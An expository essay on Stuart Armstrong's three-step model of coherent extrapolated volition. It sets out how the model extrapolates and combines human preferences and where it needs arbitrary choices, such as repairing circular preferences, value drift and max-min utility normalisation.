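# Stuart Armstrong's models of coherent extrapolated volition, and where they become arbitrary

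## Coherent extrapolated volition and Armstrong's three-step model

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), put it forward in 2004. Programmers would build an AI that works out what human beings would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then acts on the answer, rather than writing down what is good themselves. In December 2011 Stuart Armstrong, who disliked the idea, posted a short recipe for computing something like CEV, to give people debating it something definite to argue about. The recipe has three steps, and working through them shows where it needs decisions that CEV itself does not supply.

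### What Yudkowsky proposed

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the word "volition" with an example in which a man called Fred chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. The diamond is actually in box B, so a helper who gives him box A follows his instruction but doesn't get him what he wants. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

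Extrapolating a person's volition means predicting what an improved version of that person would choose. Yudkowsky names four kinds of improvement. First, the person knows more, as in Fred's case. Second, the person thinks faster or better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Third, the person is closer to who they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. Fourth, people have "grown up farther together", because a model of someone developing in isolation would miss the influence of others, including whatever makes people kinder.

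Because there are billions of volitions, Yudkowsky requires them to be "coherent", which he defines as strong agreement among many extrapolated people, with no strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI needs wide agreement to steer the world into a particular future, but much less to block one. Wishes count for less where they are unpredictable ("spread"), self-contradictory ("muddle") or remote from anything the present person could understand ("distance"). If the overall result is too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

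Yudkowsky rejects the shorter route of writing a list of good principles into the machine, because a list leaves things out. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and even if programmers managed to copy ten of them, the AI would disregard the rest. It might take away everyone's liberty to keep them from harm. The programmers may also be wrong about morality, and they have no special right to decide for everyone else. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry that restates the proposal, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle. Asking the AI to work out what people would want on reflection leaves room for correcting such a mistake.

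### Why Armstrong wanted a model

Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, mostly on how to control AI systems. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers an AI that might seize the detonator its makers would use to destroy it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that manipulate the process by which they learn their values. Armstrong posted *CEV-inspired models* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, on 7 December 2011, according to the forum's mirror at GreaterWrong (2011).

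A recent thread prompted Armstrong's post. By his admittedly exaggerated account, its participants had agreed only that CEV might or might not do certain things. The thread may have been the discussion under *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the LessWrong user XiXiDu. People there debated the CEV of dogs and of a roundworm, and a commenter on Armstrong's post recalled having proposed a worm in an earlier thread. XiXiDu argued that a hunter-gatherer who learned enough might end up caring about abstract mathematics, so extrapolation would replace a person's values instead of uncovering them. One reply was that the AI would ask the improved person what his earlier, more ignorant self should want, not what he now wants for himself. Neither side could show that the other was wrong, because neither could compute anything.

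Armstrong objected that arguments of this sort only report how people feel, and he called undefined models "intuition pumps for whatever people feel about them". He could invent a chain of steps that led his own CEV to want the death of the universe (his later story *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013), is about drifting values). But he gave such a chain no more credit than the claim that CEV would solve every problem and "make lots of cute puppies". Even a bad model would yield predictions, and people could then improve it.

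### The procedure

| Step | Input | What the AI does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | One person's actual choices, and predictions of that person's choices in other situations | Reads a preference off each choice | A large set of preferences, perhaps inconsistent |
| Extrapolation | That set of preferences | Predicts how the person would resolve each inconsistency if asked | A utility function for that person |
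| Coherence | The utility functions of all existing people | Rescales them by a common rule and adds them | One utility function for the AI to maximise |

The Volition step relies on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices rather than their statements. Actual choices cover very little. For example, nobody has had to choose between two plans for the next million years. So the AI also predicts what the person would decide in situations that have never come up.

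Choices gathered in this way can be inconsistent. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like these by arranging three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Such preferences violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No set of scores can represent them, because onions would need a higher score than themselves.

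Independence requires that a person who prefers A to B also prefer the gamble "A with probability p, otherwise C" to the gamble "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any third outcome C and any probability p above zero. Someone who likes onion pizza better than pineapple should also prefer a coin toss between onion pizza and no dinner to a coin toss between pineapple pizza and no dinner, because the gambles differ only in the prize. People break this rule too, often when one of the options is a sure thing.

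When the AI finds a violation in the Extrapolation step, it turns to the person's meta-preferences, the preferences people have about their own preferences. It predicts what the person would say if asked to resolve the conflict. Many people have never heard of transitivity and would see no reason to care about it. For them the AI derives several consistent sets of preferences from their choices and predicts which set they would pick. The pizza eater's menu might hold three rankings, each of which reverses just one of the original choices:

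- onions, pineapple, mushrooms
- pineapple, mushrooms, onions
- mushrooms, onions, pineapple

These repairs are meant to produce a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score such that the person always takes the option with the highest expected score (the average score, weighted by probability). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone with transitive and independent preferences has such a function, provided they can compare any two options and consider no outcome infinitely better or worse than another. Armstrong skipped these last two conditions, telling readers to wave their hands and pretend never to have heard of the difficulties.

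One difficulty Armstrong named is refusal to choose. A person may decline to rank a life in music against a life in medicine, and also decline to call them equally good. Another is lexicographic preference, in which a less important consideration only breaks ties in a more important one, as later letters do in alphabetical order. Someone who would accept no sum of money for the slightest added risk to a child has such a preference, and ordinary numbers cannot express it. Non-standard reals, a number system with infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, can, but Armstrong set them aside as well. They would have fitted badly with his last step, because squeezing a person's infinite scale into the interval from 0 to 1 makes all of that person's everyday preferences infinitesimal.

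Even a well-behaved utility function has no fixed zero or unit. Suppose a person scores mushrooms 0, pineapple 0.6 and onions 1. They are indifferent between pineapple for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of onions and a 40% chance of mushrooms. Scores of 10, 70 and 110 describe the same preferences, since 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 10 = 70. In general, U and aU + b express the same preferences whenever a is positive, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. The choice of scale makes no difference for one person, but it matters when the AI adds different people's utilities, because people whose scores are on a larger scale have more influence on the total. When a commenter on *CEV-inspired models* raised this point, Armstrong replied that this was why he normalised the utilities before adding them.

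Normalisation rescales everyone by a common rule. Armstrong's provisional choice was max-min normalisation. For each person i, let M be the expected utility that person would get if the AI did exactly what he or she wanted, and m the expected utility if the AI worked entirely against him or her. The AI then picks the course of action that maximises

Σᵢ (Uᵢ − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ),

where the sum runs over every person now alive. Armstrong offered the rule as a cheap method with surprisingly good properties, to serve while he and his colleagues looked for sensible alternatives.

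### Where the model departs from the original

Armstrong's procedure doesn't model what people would want if they learned more, thought longer or grew up. Fred can still get his diamond if the AI scores outcomes (Fred with a diamond, Fred with an empty box) and uses its own knowledge of the boxes to choose between them. But knowledge can also change which outcomes a person prefers. Arbital's example is someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Armstrong's AI consults meta-preferences only when it finds an inconsistency. A steady wish for revenge is consistent, so it enters the sum unchanged. Fred's wish to kill Steve also enters unchanged if he would act on it every time, no matter how much he longs to be free of hatred.

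The model could be defended on the grounds that the hypothetical choices might include those Fred would make after a year of study. But the AI would then have one verdict from Fred as he is and another from Fred after that year, and Armstrong gave no rule for preferring the educated Fred.

Armstrong changes "coherence" more deeply, from Yudkowsky's test that people's wishes can fail to a sum that always produces a result. Suppose that six people want the world to run under rule P and four want rule Q, and that each gives 1 to their favoured rule and 0 to the other. P totals 6 and Q totals 4, so the AI imposes P. It would do the same if a thousand people split 501 to 499. On the 2004 definition, such strong disagreement destroys coherence, and the AI has no mandate to impose either rule. Arbital illustrates the intended behaviour by saying that the AI should stop a machine that would turn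 everyone into paperclips, but should not interfere with what people put on their pizza.

Armstrong's AI can leave people alone too, but only if that option has the highest total. If each of the ten people gives 0.5 to having no rule, that option totals 5 and loses to P. If each gives it 0.7, it wins. Armstrong's model also lacks the extra caution about acting, since a gain of 0.1 for one person exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 for another.

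In fairness to Armstrong, Yudkowsky's original proposal was also unfinished. Yudkowsky wanted strong wishes to outweigh weak ones, which requires some way of comparing strength between people, but his paper contains no formula for it. Armstrong at least proposed one. Yudkowsky also reconsidered his rules on coherence and influence. In a passage added before publication, he moved them from the starting program to a set of features that people might choose later, because he feared that an AI that needed wide agreement for every change would stay stuck with the programmers' first attempt.

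Yudkowsky meant CEV as an "initial dynamic" that the AI would use to work out what procedure humanity wants, and could then replace with that procedure. Armstrong's model instead ends in a fixed utility function, although one commenter suggested running it repeatedly on its own rules.

### How CEV stands now

In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky now reserves CEV for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target. He recommends that a first AI carry out limited tasks instead. An AI pursuing CEV would act on its own and without a fixed end point, the goal involves recursion, and interpreting even a phrase like "know more" seems to require human values. Agreement remains central in the entry. The AI should ignore matters on which extrapolated wishes do not cohere, and if they cohere on nothing, somebody has probably defined extrapolation badly.

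Yudkowsky was even more doubtful in a 2023 note. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that, under one bargaining scheme for combining people's wishes, a spiteful 1% of the population could extort everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" even with a long time to deliberate. By "baseline" he meant people of ordinary intelligence.

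In 2026 participants in a forum discussion disagreed over whether Yudkowsky had abandoned CEV. One wrote that he had disavowed it almost immediately. Another denied this and defended CEV as a natural point of agreement on how to share the gains from AI fairly. The first claim was based on a wiki entry, according to which Yudkowsky soon considered CEV obsolete and had conflated two purposes. One participant could not find the source of the remark about conflation, which is the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky writes there that he had been "conflating the two purposes" of CEV, as a starting procedure and as a "Nice Place to Live", and that the essay is already obsolete. He then revises the rules about coherence and influence but keeps the proposal, though he says he may scrap it in 2005.

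The participant who had spoken of disavowal conceded that it was probably the wrong word, but still objected that people would give different answers if they were extrapolated in different directions or idealised in different ways.

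## Extrapolating one person's values

An AI can extrapolate even one person's taste in drinks in several directions. Suppose Ana picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. Like the pizza eater, she has gone round in a circle, and Armstrong's AI can break it by reversing any one of her choices:

| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | Coffee, juice, tea |
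| Coffee over juice | Juice, tea, coffee |
| Juice over tea | Tea, coffee, juice |

Each repair puts a different drink first and contradicts exactly one of Ana's choices, so a rule of changing as little as possible leaves them tied. Her choices also don't show which preference is weakest, because they record only what she took, not how much she cared.

The model therefore depends on which ranking Ana would like to have. She may have a good reason for choosing one, for instance that she took juice over tea only because the day was hot. But she may instead judge each ranking by the drink at the top. She would then prefer the tea-first ranking to the coffee-first one, coffee-first to juice-first, and juice-first to tea-first, so her preferences among the rankings would be circular too.

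The result then depends on the menu. Suppose the AI asks her to choose between two rankings, then between the winner and the third. If it starts with tea-first and coffee-first, tea-first wins the first round and loses to juice-first. If it starts with coffee-first and juice-first, the final winner is tea-first. Whichever ranking the AI leaves out of the first round wins. Showing all three at once avoids this, but the AI must still decide what order to list them in and whether to offer a tie between all three drinks.

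*The Specification Trap*, a 2025 critique of fixed value specifications, rejects meta-preferences as a general solution because they are values too and can conflict in the same way. This objection is too strong for Ana's case if she has a clear view about her own tastes, but it holds if she has no such view, and Armstrong's model has no step for that situation.

People can also hold strong values without noticing that they might conflict. In his slides for *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia was a communist state that included Croatia, such a person had little need to rank the three loyalties. After the country broke up, the loyalties conflicted, and the person's earlier choices might not show which mattered most.

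### Reflecting before choosing

A commenter on the 2011 post found it odd that Armstrong used meta-preferences only for repairs, and thought a theory should give more weight from the start to the desires people approve of in themselves. The commenter also noted a difficulty with this: people's ideal selves can be unrealistic, and people may not want to live as those selves would.

When asked what "actually want" meant, the commenter said that a person actually wants something if they would still want it after learning its consequences and reaching reflective equilibrium. Reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone's judgements and principles fit together and further reflection would change neither. Another participant asked why the AI shouldn't first simulate the person reaching that state and then ask for their preferences. Armstrong replied that this could be done, but that it was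 harder to define, because someone must say what counts as a reflective equilibrium, and harder to model, because people can't easily predict their own.

Philosophers have since made progress on the definition. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which a person alternately adjusts a theory to fit their judgements and their judgements to fit the theory. The model scores each combination by

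α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory fits the judgements, systematicity rewards a theory that implies a lot from a few principles, and faithfulness measures how close the judgements remain to the original ones.

Suppose someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five, but may divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. The principle "let five die if saving them requires killing one" explains the first two judgements but contradicts the third. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the model selects the principle and drops the judgement about diverting the trolley. More weight on faithfulness would favour keeping that judgement, and the idea of equilibrium does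 not determine the weights.

Even with the weights fixed, the process doesn't always have a single result. In computer simulations with seven statements and randomly generated arguments, 13,621 starting positions led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of them led to exactly one. The rest could reach more than one because the model broke ties at random. Among 2,444 pairs of simulated people who began with different judgements and each had only one equilibrium, 648 pairs reached the same one. Reflective equilibrium can therefore be computed, at least on a small scale, but it leaves the AI with more than one possible answer.

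### Letting each version choose the next

Another proposal in the 2011 thread would let the procedure correct itself. Programmers would start with CEV-0, a version full of arbitrary but sensible-looking decisions. They would ask it how CEV-1 should combine people's preferences, repair inconsistent ones, weigh what people say against what they choose, and treat animals or people in comas. Its answers would define CEV-1, which would answer the same questions about CEV-2, and so on.

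The proposer saw four possible outcomes for this recursive CEV. This table illustrates them with invented rules and a single number, v, for how much a chicken's interests count relative to a human's.

| Fate | How each version sets the next v | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | Takes the average of v and 0.2 | v approaches 0.2 from any start |
| Oscillation | Takes 1 − v | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on |
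| Divergence | Doubles v | Starting from 0.1, a chicken outweighs a human after four rounds |
| Dependence on the start | Halves v if it is below 0.5, otherwise takes the average of v and 1 | v approaches 0 or 1 |

The outcome would be independent of the programmers' first guesses only if the process had a single fixed point. The proposer suggested basic sanity checks to prevent divergence, but admitted that they might encode present biases or miss an unforeseen kind of madness. There was no remedy for dependence on the starting point, which the proposer compared to different cultures or interest groups each pushing the rules that benefit them most.

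Armstrong answered that once a version of the values becomes a utility function, it will generally never change again. An AI that maximises a utility function judges any proposed replacement by that same function, and a replacement with different goals will usually score worse. The process would therefore tend to stop at the first such version, whether or not it was a good one.

Yudkowsky had foreseen some of this in 2004. He thought different starting definitions of volition might lead to different self-consistent end points, or all to roughly the same one. A CEV could check whether one end point stood out. If several remained, each best by its own standard, he was willing to accept any of them as long as people ended up in a good place to live. He also saw that the process needs a definite beginning. You can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more, and then repeat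 the question using the answer, but it makes no sense to ask what definition of an unknown word, "flongy", you would choose if you were flongier.

### Mahatma Armstrong

Armstrong's main objection to CEV was that he didn't trust extrapolation, even of his own values. In his 2013 story, Armstrong imagined himself changing in seven stages:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and increases his concern for animals.
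3. Armstrong 3 wonders why he should value humans more than animals, and decides to care equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 concludes that there is beauty in everything, and makes himself value everything.
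7. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

Armstrong uses the story to argue only that such drift is possible. He concluded that his initial values should dominate whenever they conflict sharply with the extrapolated ones. He argued that you may trust the person you want to be to do the right things without trusting that person to want to become the right person, especially several steps later.

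He also denied that Armstrong 7's values count for more because they developed from his own. Torture could probably make him accept any values, and nobody would say that those were what he really wanted. He imagined someone objecting that this case is different, because Armstrong 7 lies at the end of a path that Armstrong 1 would choose to follow. He replied that now that he knows where the path goes, he must change it. He might have to give up wanting to be more altruistic, wanting to learn, or altering his own motives. These all sound good to him, but not if they lead to Armstrong 7.

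### Could a better procedure stop the drift?

Several commenters thought that a wiser Armstrong would notice the bad reasoning. To "value all worthwhile things" is circular, because it means valuing whatever is valuable. A blurred boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't make all living things equally sentient. Someone who valued everything could preserve the information in life's genes by confining life to its home planet instead of destroying it. Armstrong told one critic to substitute their own value drift if his example didn't work for them.

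That answer is fair but incomplete. The critics found mistakes in the later stages, but wanting to care more about strangers or animals is not a mistake in logic. Commenters disagreed about where the story first goes wrong, with one choosing the first step and another the last. A third imagined showing the story to the AI as an example of what CEV shouldn't do. In this scenario, the AI asks for a general rule that forbids the bad step. The user isn't clever enough to state one and asks to be made a little smarter. The AI then asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

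A different reply was that Armstrong 1 must approve each change. If each version needs only the approval of the one before it, the story doesn't change, because every Armstrong in it already chooses his successor. For the reply to work, Armstrong 1 has to judge the later versions himself, or the AI has to predict everything that will follow from a change and refuse to make it if he would object to the result. But this would also prevent a racist from ever becoming less racist, if he objects now to what he would believe with more evidence and fewer biases. The commenter who raised this problem suggested, as a compromise, that the AI move at most two or three steps from the present person. That limits both damage and improvement, and someone also has to decide how large a step is.

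One proposal was to have the two Armstrongs debate instead, and to count Armstrong 7's values if he could convince Armstrong 1. Somebody asked how the AI would tell an argument from hypnosis or manipulation. The proposer ruled out any method that the other side would consider unfair if it knew all the facts. A critic pointed out that this must mean all the morally relevant facts, and that an AI that already knew which facts those were wouldn't need CEV. The proposer eventually accepted that a racist who heard every fact he considered relevant might remain a racist.

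One commenter applied the "coherent" in CEV to a single person. The AI would extrapolate Armstrong in many reasonable ways and keep only what he wanted in nearly all of them. His wish to end involuntary human death would probably survive, while his wishes about simpler animals would be less certain to. This is the most promising of the replies, because a single strange path could no longer determine the outcome. But the outcome still depends on which paths count as reasonable. If many paths like Armstrong 7's do, even the wish to preserve human life may drop out. Excluding those paths requires a justification, and rejecting them because the ending is horrible gives Armstrong 1 a veto again.

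Others denied that Armstrong 1 should have a veto at all, because he hasn't heard the arguments and his own values may have consequences even more absurd than those he rejects. Population ethics, which deals with how many people there should be and how well off, has theorems showing that every theory in the field violates some highly intuitive requirement, so a strange conclusion isn't necessarily wrong. The commenter who made this argument still considered the seven stages ridiculous, but because of the reasoning at each stage rather than the final result.

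Yudkowsky asked in 2004 whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people alive today. Even so, he considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and give a single yes or no. He left open whether such a judge was necessary.

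The examples of racism and slavery are persuasive because modern readers already know which side was right. Nobody knows which side is right in the case of Armstrong 7, so the examples show only that a veto can be mistaken, not that this one is.

### The order of the facts

The Mahatma story needs at least one doubtful step, but another comment on it describes a problem that arises even when every step is sound. No human brain can hold all knowledge about the universe, so an AI that extrapolates what someone would want if they "knew more" must choose which facts to give them, and in what order. The person might come to care more about others after a hundred heartwarming stories, or less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly, even if every story were true and they responded sensibly to each one.

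This makes the result path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the route as well as on the starting point and the facts. There is no natural order for the AI to choose. It could try many orders and look for agreement, but it would then need a rule for which orders to try and how much agreement is enough.

Agreement between end points would not settle the matter either. One commenter suggested looking at the attractors, the end points that many different starting values lead to. If there are only a few, the outcome depends more on the process than on the person's original values. Another commenter replied that this might instead be evidence of an objective morality. A third thought that ten trillion starting points with a thousand attractors would refute objective morality and show that the process was flawed. A fourth replied that good searches often have far fewer end points than starting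 points. The number of end points alone can't show who is right, since a process that turned everyone into the same fanatic would have only one.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's original version of CEV has some protection against these problems, but Armstrong's three steps leave it out. Two of Yudkowsky's three measures are spread and muddle, which he explains with a banana. Your volition has spread if there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI can't predict. It has muddle if you would refuse the banana when you had it and complain when you didn't. Ana's circular preferences among drinks are also muddle. The original CEV would give her wishes less weight, whereas Armstrong's model tries to repair them.

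Spread better addresses the problem that the order of the facts can affect the result. If an AI found that Ana became generous after one set of stories and callous after another, it should treat her future values as unsettled and leave her options open. But it would have to try both sets to find this out. If the programmers' method of extrapolation always used the same order, the AI might see a predictable result and no spread.

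Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it "blankly incomprehensible", which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous. Armstrong 7 doesn't fit this scale neatly, because Armstrong 1 fully understands his plan and finds it appalling.

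The AI should also give distant selves more weight when they want to prevent something than when they want something done. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By this rule, Armstrong 7's order to destroy all life would count for little. A milder demand from him, that nobody break rocks or let animals hunt, would count for more because it only prevents things.

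So the safeguards would probably block the ending of the story, but they would not show whether Armstrong 7 is a corrupted or an enlightened version of Armstrong. They also need thresholds. Yudkowsky called the three quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) sets some limits that do not depend on the extrapolation. It objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" and proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. An AI with this floor would refuse to deceive even if idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception. The floor resembles Armstrong's wish to let some present values take precedence, but it does not help the AI choose between two extrapolations that are both honest and lawful.

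### Does reflection converge?

Armstrong later came to think that the problem was the idea of finding a person's true values. In *Learning (meta-)preferences* he considers an AI that learns a person's goals by assuming that the person knows them and tries to achieve them. Since people don't fully know their goals, the AI could legitimately conclude that their choices reveal their real preferences, or that their statements do, and nothing in the design favours either conclusion. *Why we need a theory of human values* extends the point to the unprecedented situations that a powerful AI might create. In those situations, choices, statements, later regret and CEV might all give different answers, and the AI would need a further method for choosing among them.

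In a forum exchange about combining conflicting values, Armstrong said he was entirely convinced that people have no true values of the kind his questioner hoped to find. Deriving a set of values from a person's behaviour and mental processes requires extra assumptions. Different assumptions give different values, and people have no principled way to choose between them except their own contradictory and incomplete meta-preferences.

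His questioner agreed that this was true today, but asked how Armstrong could be sure it wouldn't improve, given that philosophy makes progress. Armstrong replied that progress means discovering what is true, which may not make things easier. Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt was correct even though it made computing more complicated. Armstrong allowed that some sets of moral axioms might be almost objectively better than others, but he expected no complete ranking and no best set. His analogy with Turing doesn't prove that the situation won't improve, so the questioner's objection still holds in part. But an AI that needs an answer now can't use an argument that philosophers may find later.

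Recent work has mostly moved closer to Armstrong's view. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) treats the convergence of ideal reasoners as an optional axiom, like Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers dropped to obtain other consistent geometries. It pictures social progress as stitching together many different patches instead of a single human volition.

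Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that present moral agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, because people have reflected so little. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If there are no objective moral facts, each person must also choose how to reflect, including how to resolve inconsistencies (if they care about consistency at all), how much to trust intuitions against simple theories, and how far from their present views they are willing to go. Correcting factual and logical errors would not settle these choices. The argument is weaker if moral facts do exist, although Forethought adds that people might then refuse to learn them or fail to act on them.

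Defenders of CEV have conceded much of this. In a 2024 forum discussion, a critic collected years of objections, including that your mood when you hear an argument can affect whether you come to trust it. One participant called it "pretty clearly correct" that CEV couldn't produce a single best answer, since different experiences lead people to different values, but would be happy with a random pick from the many worlds that humanity would love compared with life today. Another guessed that extrapolation gives a fairly steady direction at first and splits into many end points only as the AI thinks longer. On that view, the AI should stop early and treat CEV more as a general direction than as a formula.

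The critic doubted that any substantial part of human values is coherent enough for the AI to act on. A defender invited him to hand over all the money in his bank account if he had no coherent preferences. The critic answered that he did want to keep his money, but that this was a preference of his present self, not of an idealised future version.

The defenders are right that having several acceptable answers is different from having none. Whether picking one at random is acceptable depends on how good the typical end point is. Forethought argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is valuable, so two people who reflected with equal care might each think the other's ideal world lacks most of what is valuable. The defenders' standard is lower, since they require only that the result be much better than life today. Many end points might meet that standard, even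 if Armstrong 7's lifeless world does not.

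## Putting different people's values on one scale

Suppose the AI has somehow settled what each person wants, so that everyone has a single utility function. Before adding these functions together, Armstrong's max-min rule rescales each one by the formula

(u − min) / (max − min).

This gives each person's best case a score of 1 and their worst case 0, with every other utility u scored in between. Subtracting min doesn't change which outcome wins, because it lowers every total by the same amount. Dividing by the gap between someone's best and worst cases can change which one wins, because the wider the gap, the less each unit of their utility counts.

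The choice of scale can greatly change the answer. Suppose one person values a chicken's life as much as a human's, and another values a human's life a million times as much as a chicken's. If the AI gives a human life a score of 1 for both people and adds up their scores, a human life is worth about two chicken lives. If it instead gives a chicken's life a score of 1 for both, a human life is worth about 500,000 chicken lives.

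### The objection from economics

A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* pointed out that economists generally consider it impossible to compare different people's utilities. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes this view as widespread and quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears. Economists therefore often rely on Pareto optimality, which doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss. But it doesn't determine how an AI should divide a cake, since every division that hands out the whole cake is Pareto-optimal.

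Armstrong replied that there are many ways to make such comparisons, but that none has most of the properties one would want. He said that max-min has more of the intuitive properties than any other method, "despite not being very intuitive itself".

Part of the disagreement is about what a comparison is for. According to a forum summary titled *the impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes how well the world matches two people's preferences from how well off those people are. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who worked with Armstrong on the problem, distinguish three purposes a rule for comparison might serve. It might describe how strong people's preferences really are. It might ignore those strengths for fairness, so that someone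 with enormously strong desires doesn't dominate everyone else. Or it might provide a common scale for reaching an agreement even though no real comparison exists. Economists' doubts apply mainly to the first purpose, which Armstrong's model doesn't need.

Giving up on description, however, makes it harder to justify any particular rule. Hausman argued that max-min was the only way to compare strengths of preference, but the economist Amartya Sen had already described an alternative in 1970 that looks just as fair. It gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and makes the scores of all their options add up to 1.

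### Cookies and whips

One commenter found a strange consequence of max-min. If Alice and Bob both like cookies, and Bob also hates being whipped, Alice gets more cookies than Bob, even if nobody ever uses a whip.

The thread gave no figures, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Alice and Bob share ten cookies, and each values n cookies at √n. Being whipped would cost Bob an amount W. Alice's scores run from 0 to √10, whereas Bob's run from −W to √10. If Alice gets a cookies and Bob gets b, the AI maximises

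√a / √10 + √b / (√10 + W).

At the best division, moving a tiny amount from one person to the other would not change the total, so a/b = ((√10 + W)/√10)².

| Cost to Bob of a whipping (W) | Alice's cookies | Bob's cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| √10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2√10 | 9 | 1 |

The commenter added that this doesn't prove the rule wrong, because things that never happen can properly affect a decision. Bob's smaller share also makes sense under max-min. When W is √10, he scores 0.5 with no cookies because nobody has whipped him. His two cookies raise that to 0.72, slightly more than the 0.71 he would get from five cookies if whips did not exist. But Bob would be unlikely to accept that not being whipped makes up for having three fewer cookies.

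A commenter in the thread suggested applying the rule only to Pareto-optimal outcomes, which would exclude things "that nobody ever wants/uses". This works for Alice and Bob. Whipping Bob is excluded because it hurts him and helps nobody. His scores then run from 0 to √10, and Alice and Bob get five cookies each.

The repair fails if anyone enjoys the whipping. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob, likes cookies as much as they do, and would very slightly enjoy seeing Bob whipped. Sparing Bob would now deprive Carol of that pleasure, so some outcomes with a whipping are Pareto-optimal and Bob's worst case is −W again. If W is √10, Alice and Carol get about 4.4 cookies each and Bob gets 1.1. If there were no whip, each would get about 3.3.

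The result is much worse if Carol cares only about the whipping. Max-min then scales her slight pleasure up to a full point. Bob loses W/(√10 + W), which is always less than a point, so the AI whips him no matter how much he would suffer or how little she would enjoy it.

### Paperclips and the size of the universe

Another commenter imagined someone who values only the number of paperclips in the universe. In a large universe, the AI might be able to make 10³⁰ paperclips, so a gift of a million would raise this person's score by only 10⁻²⁴. If there were no limit to how many the AI could make, the formula would have no maximum to divide by.

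A reply predicted that a certain proportion of the universe would probably still become paperclips. Whether it does depends on how quickly everyone else is satisfied. Suppose there is only one other person, Dana, who values a share s of the universe at √s. The AI maximises √s + (1 − s), so it gives Dana a quarter of the universe and turns the rest into paperclips. With four or more people like Dana, the paperclip lover gets nothing. But if everybody else wanted only one galaxy each, nearly all the remaining galaxies would become paperclips.

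The AI may not know how large the universe is when it sets the scale. A commenter on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) raised this problem for total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the universe can hold one unit of happy life and a 1% chance that it can hold 1,000. The total utilitarian's best case has an expected value of 10.99, so the AI divides that person's utilities by 10.99. The total utilitarian then has 91 points at stake if the universe turns out to be large and 0.09 if it turns out to be small, compared with 1 for someone whose wishes don't depend on its size.

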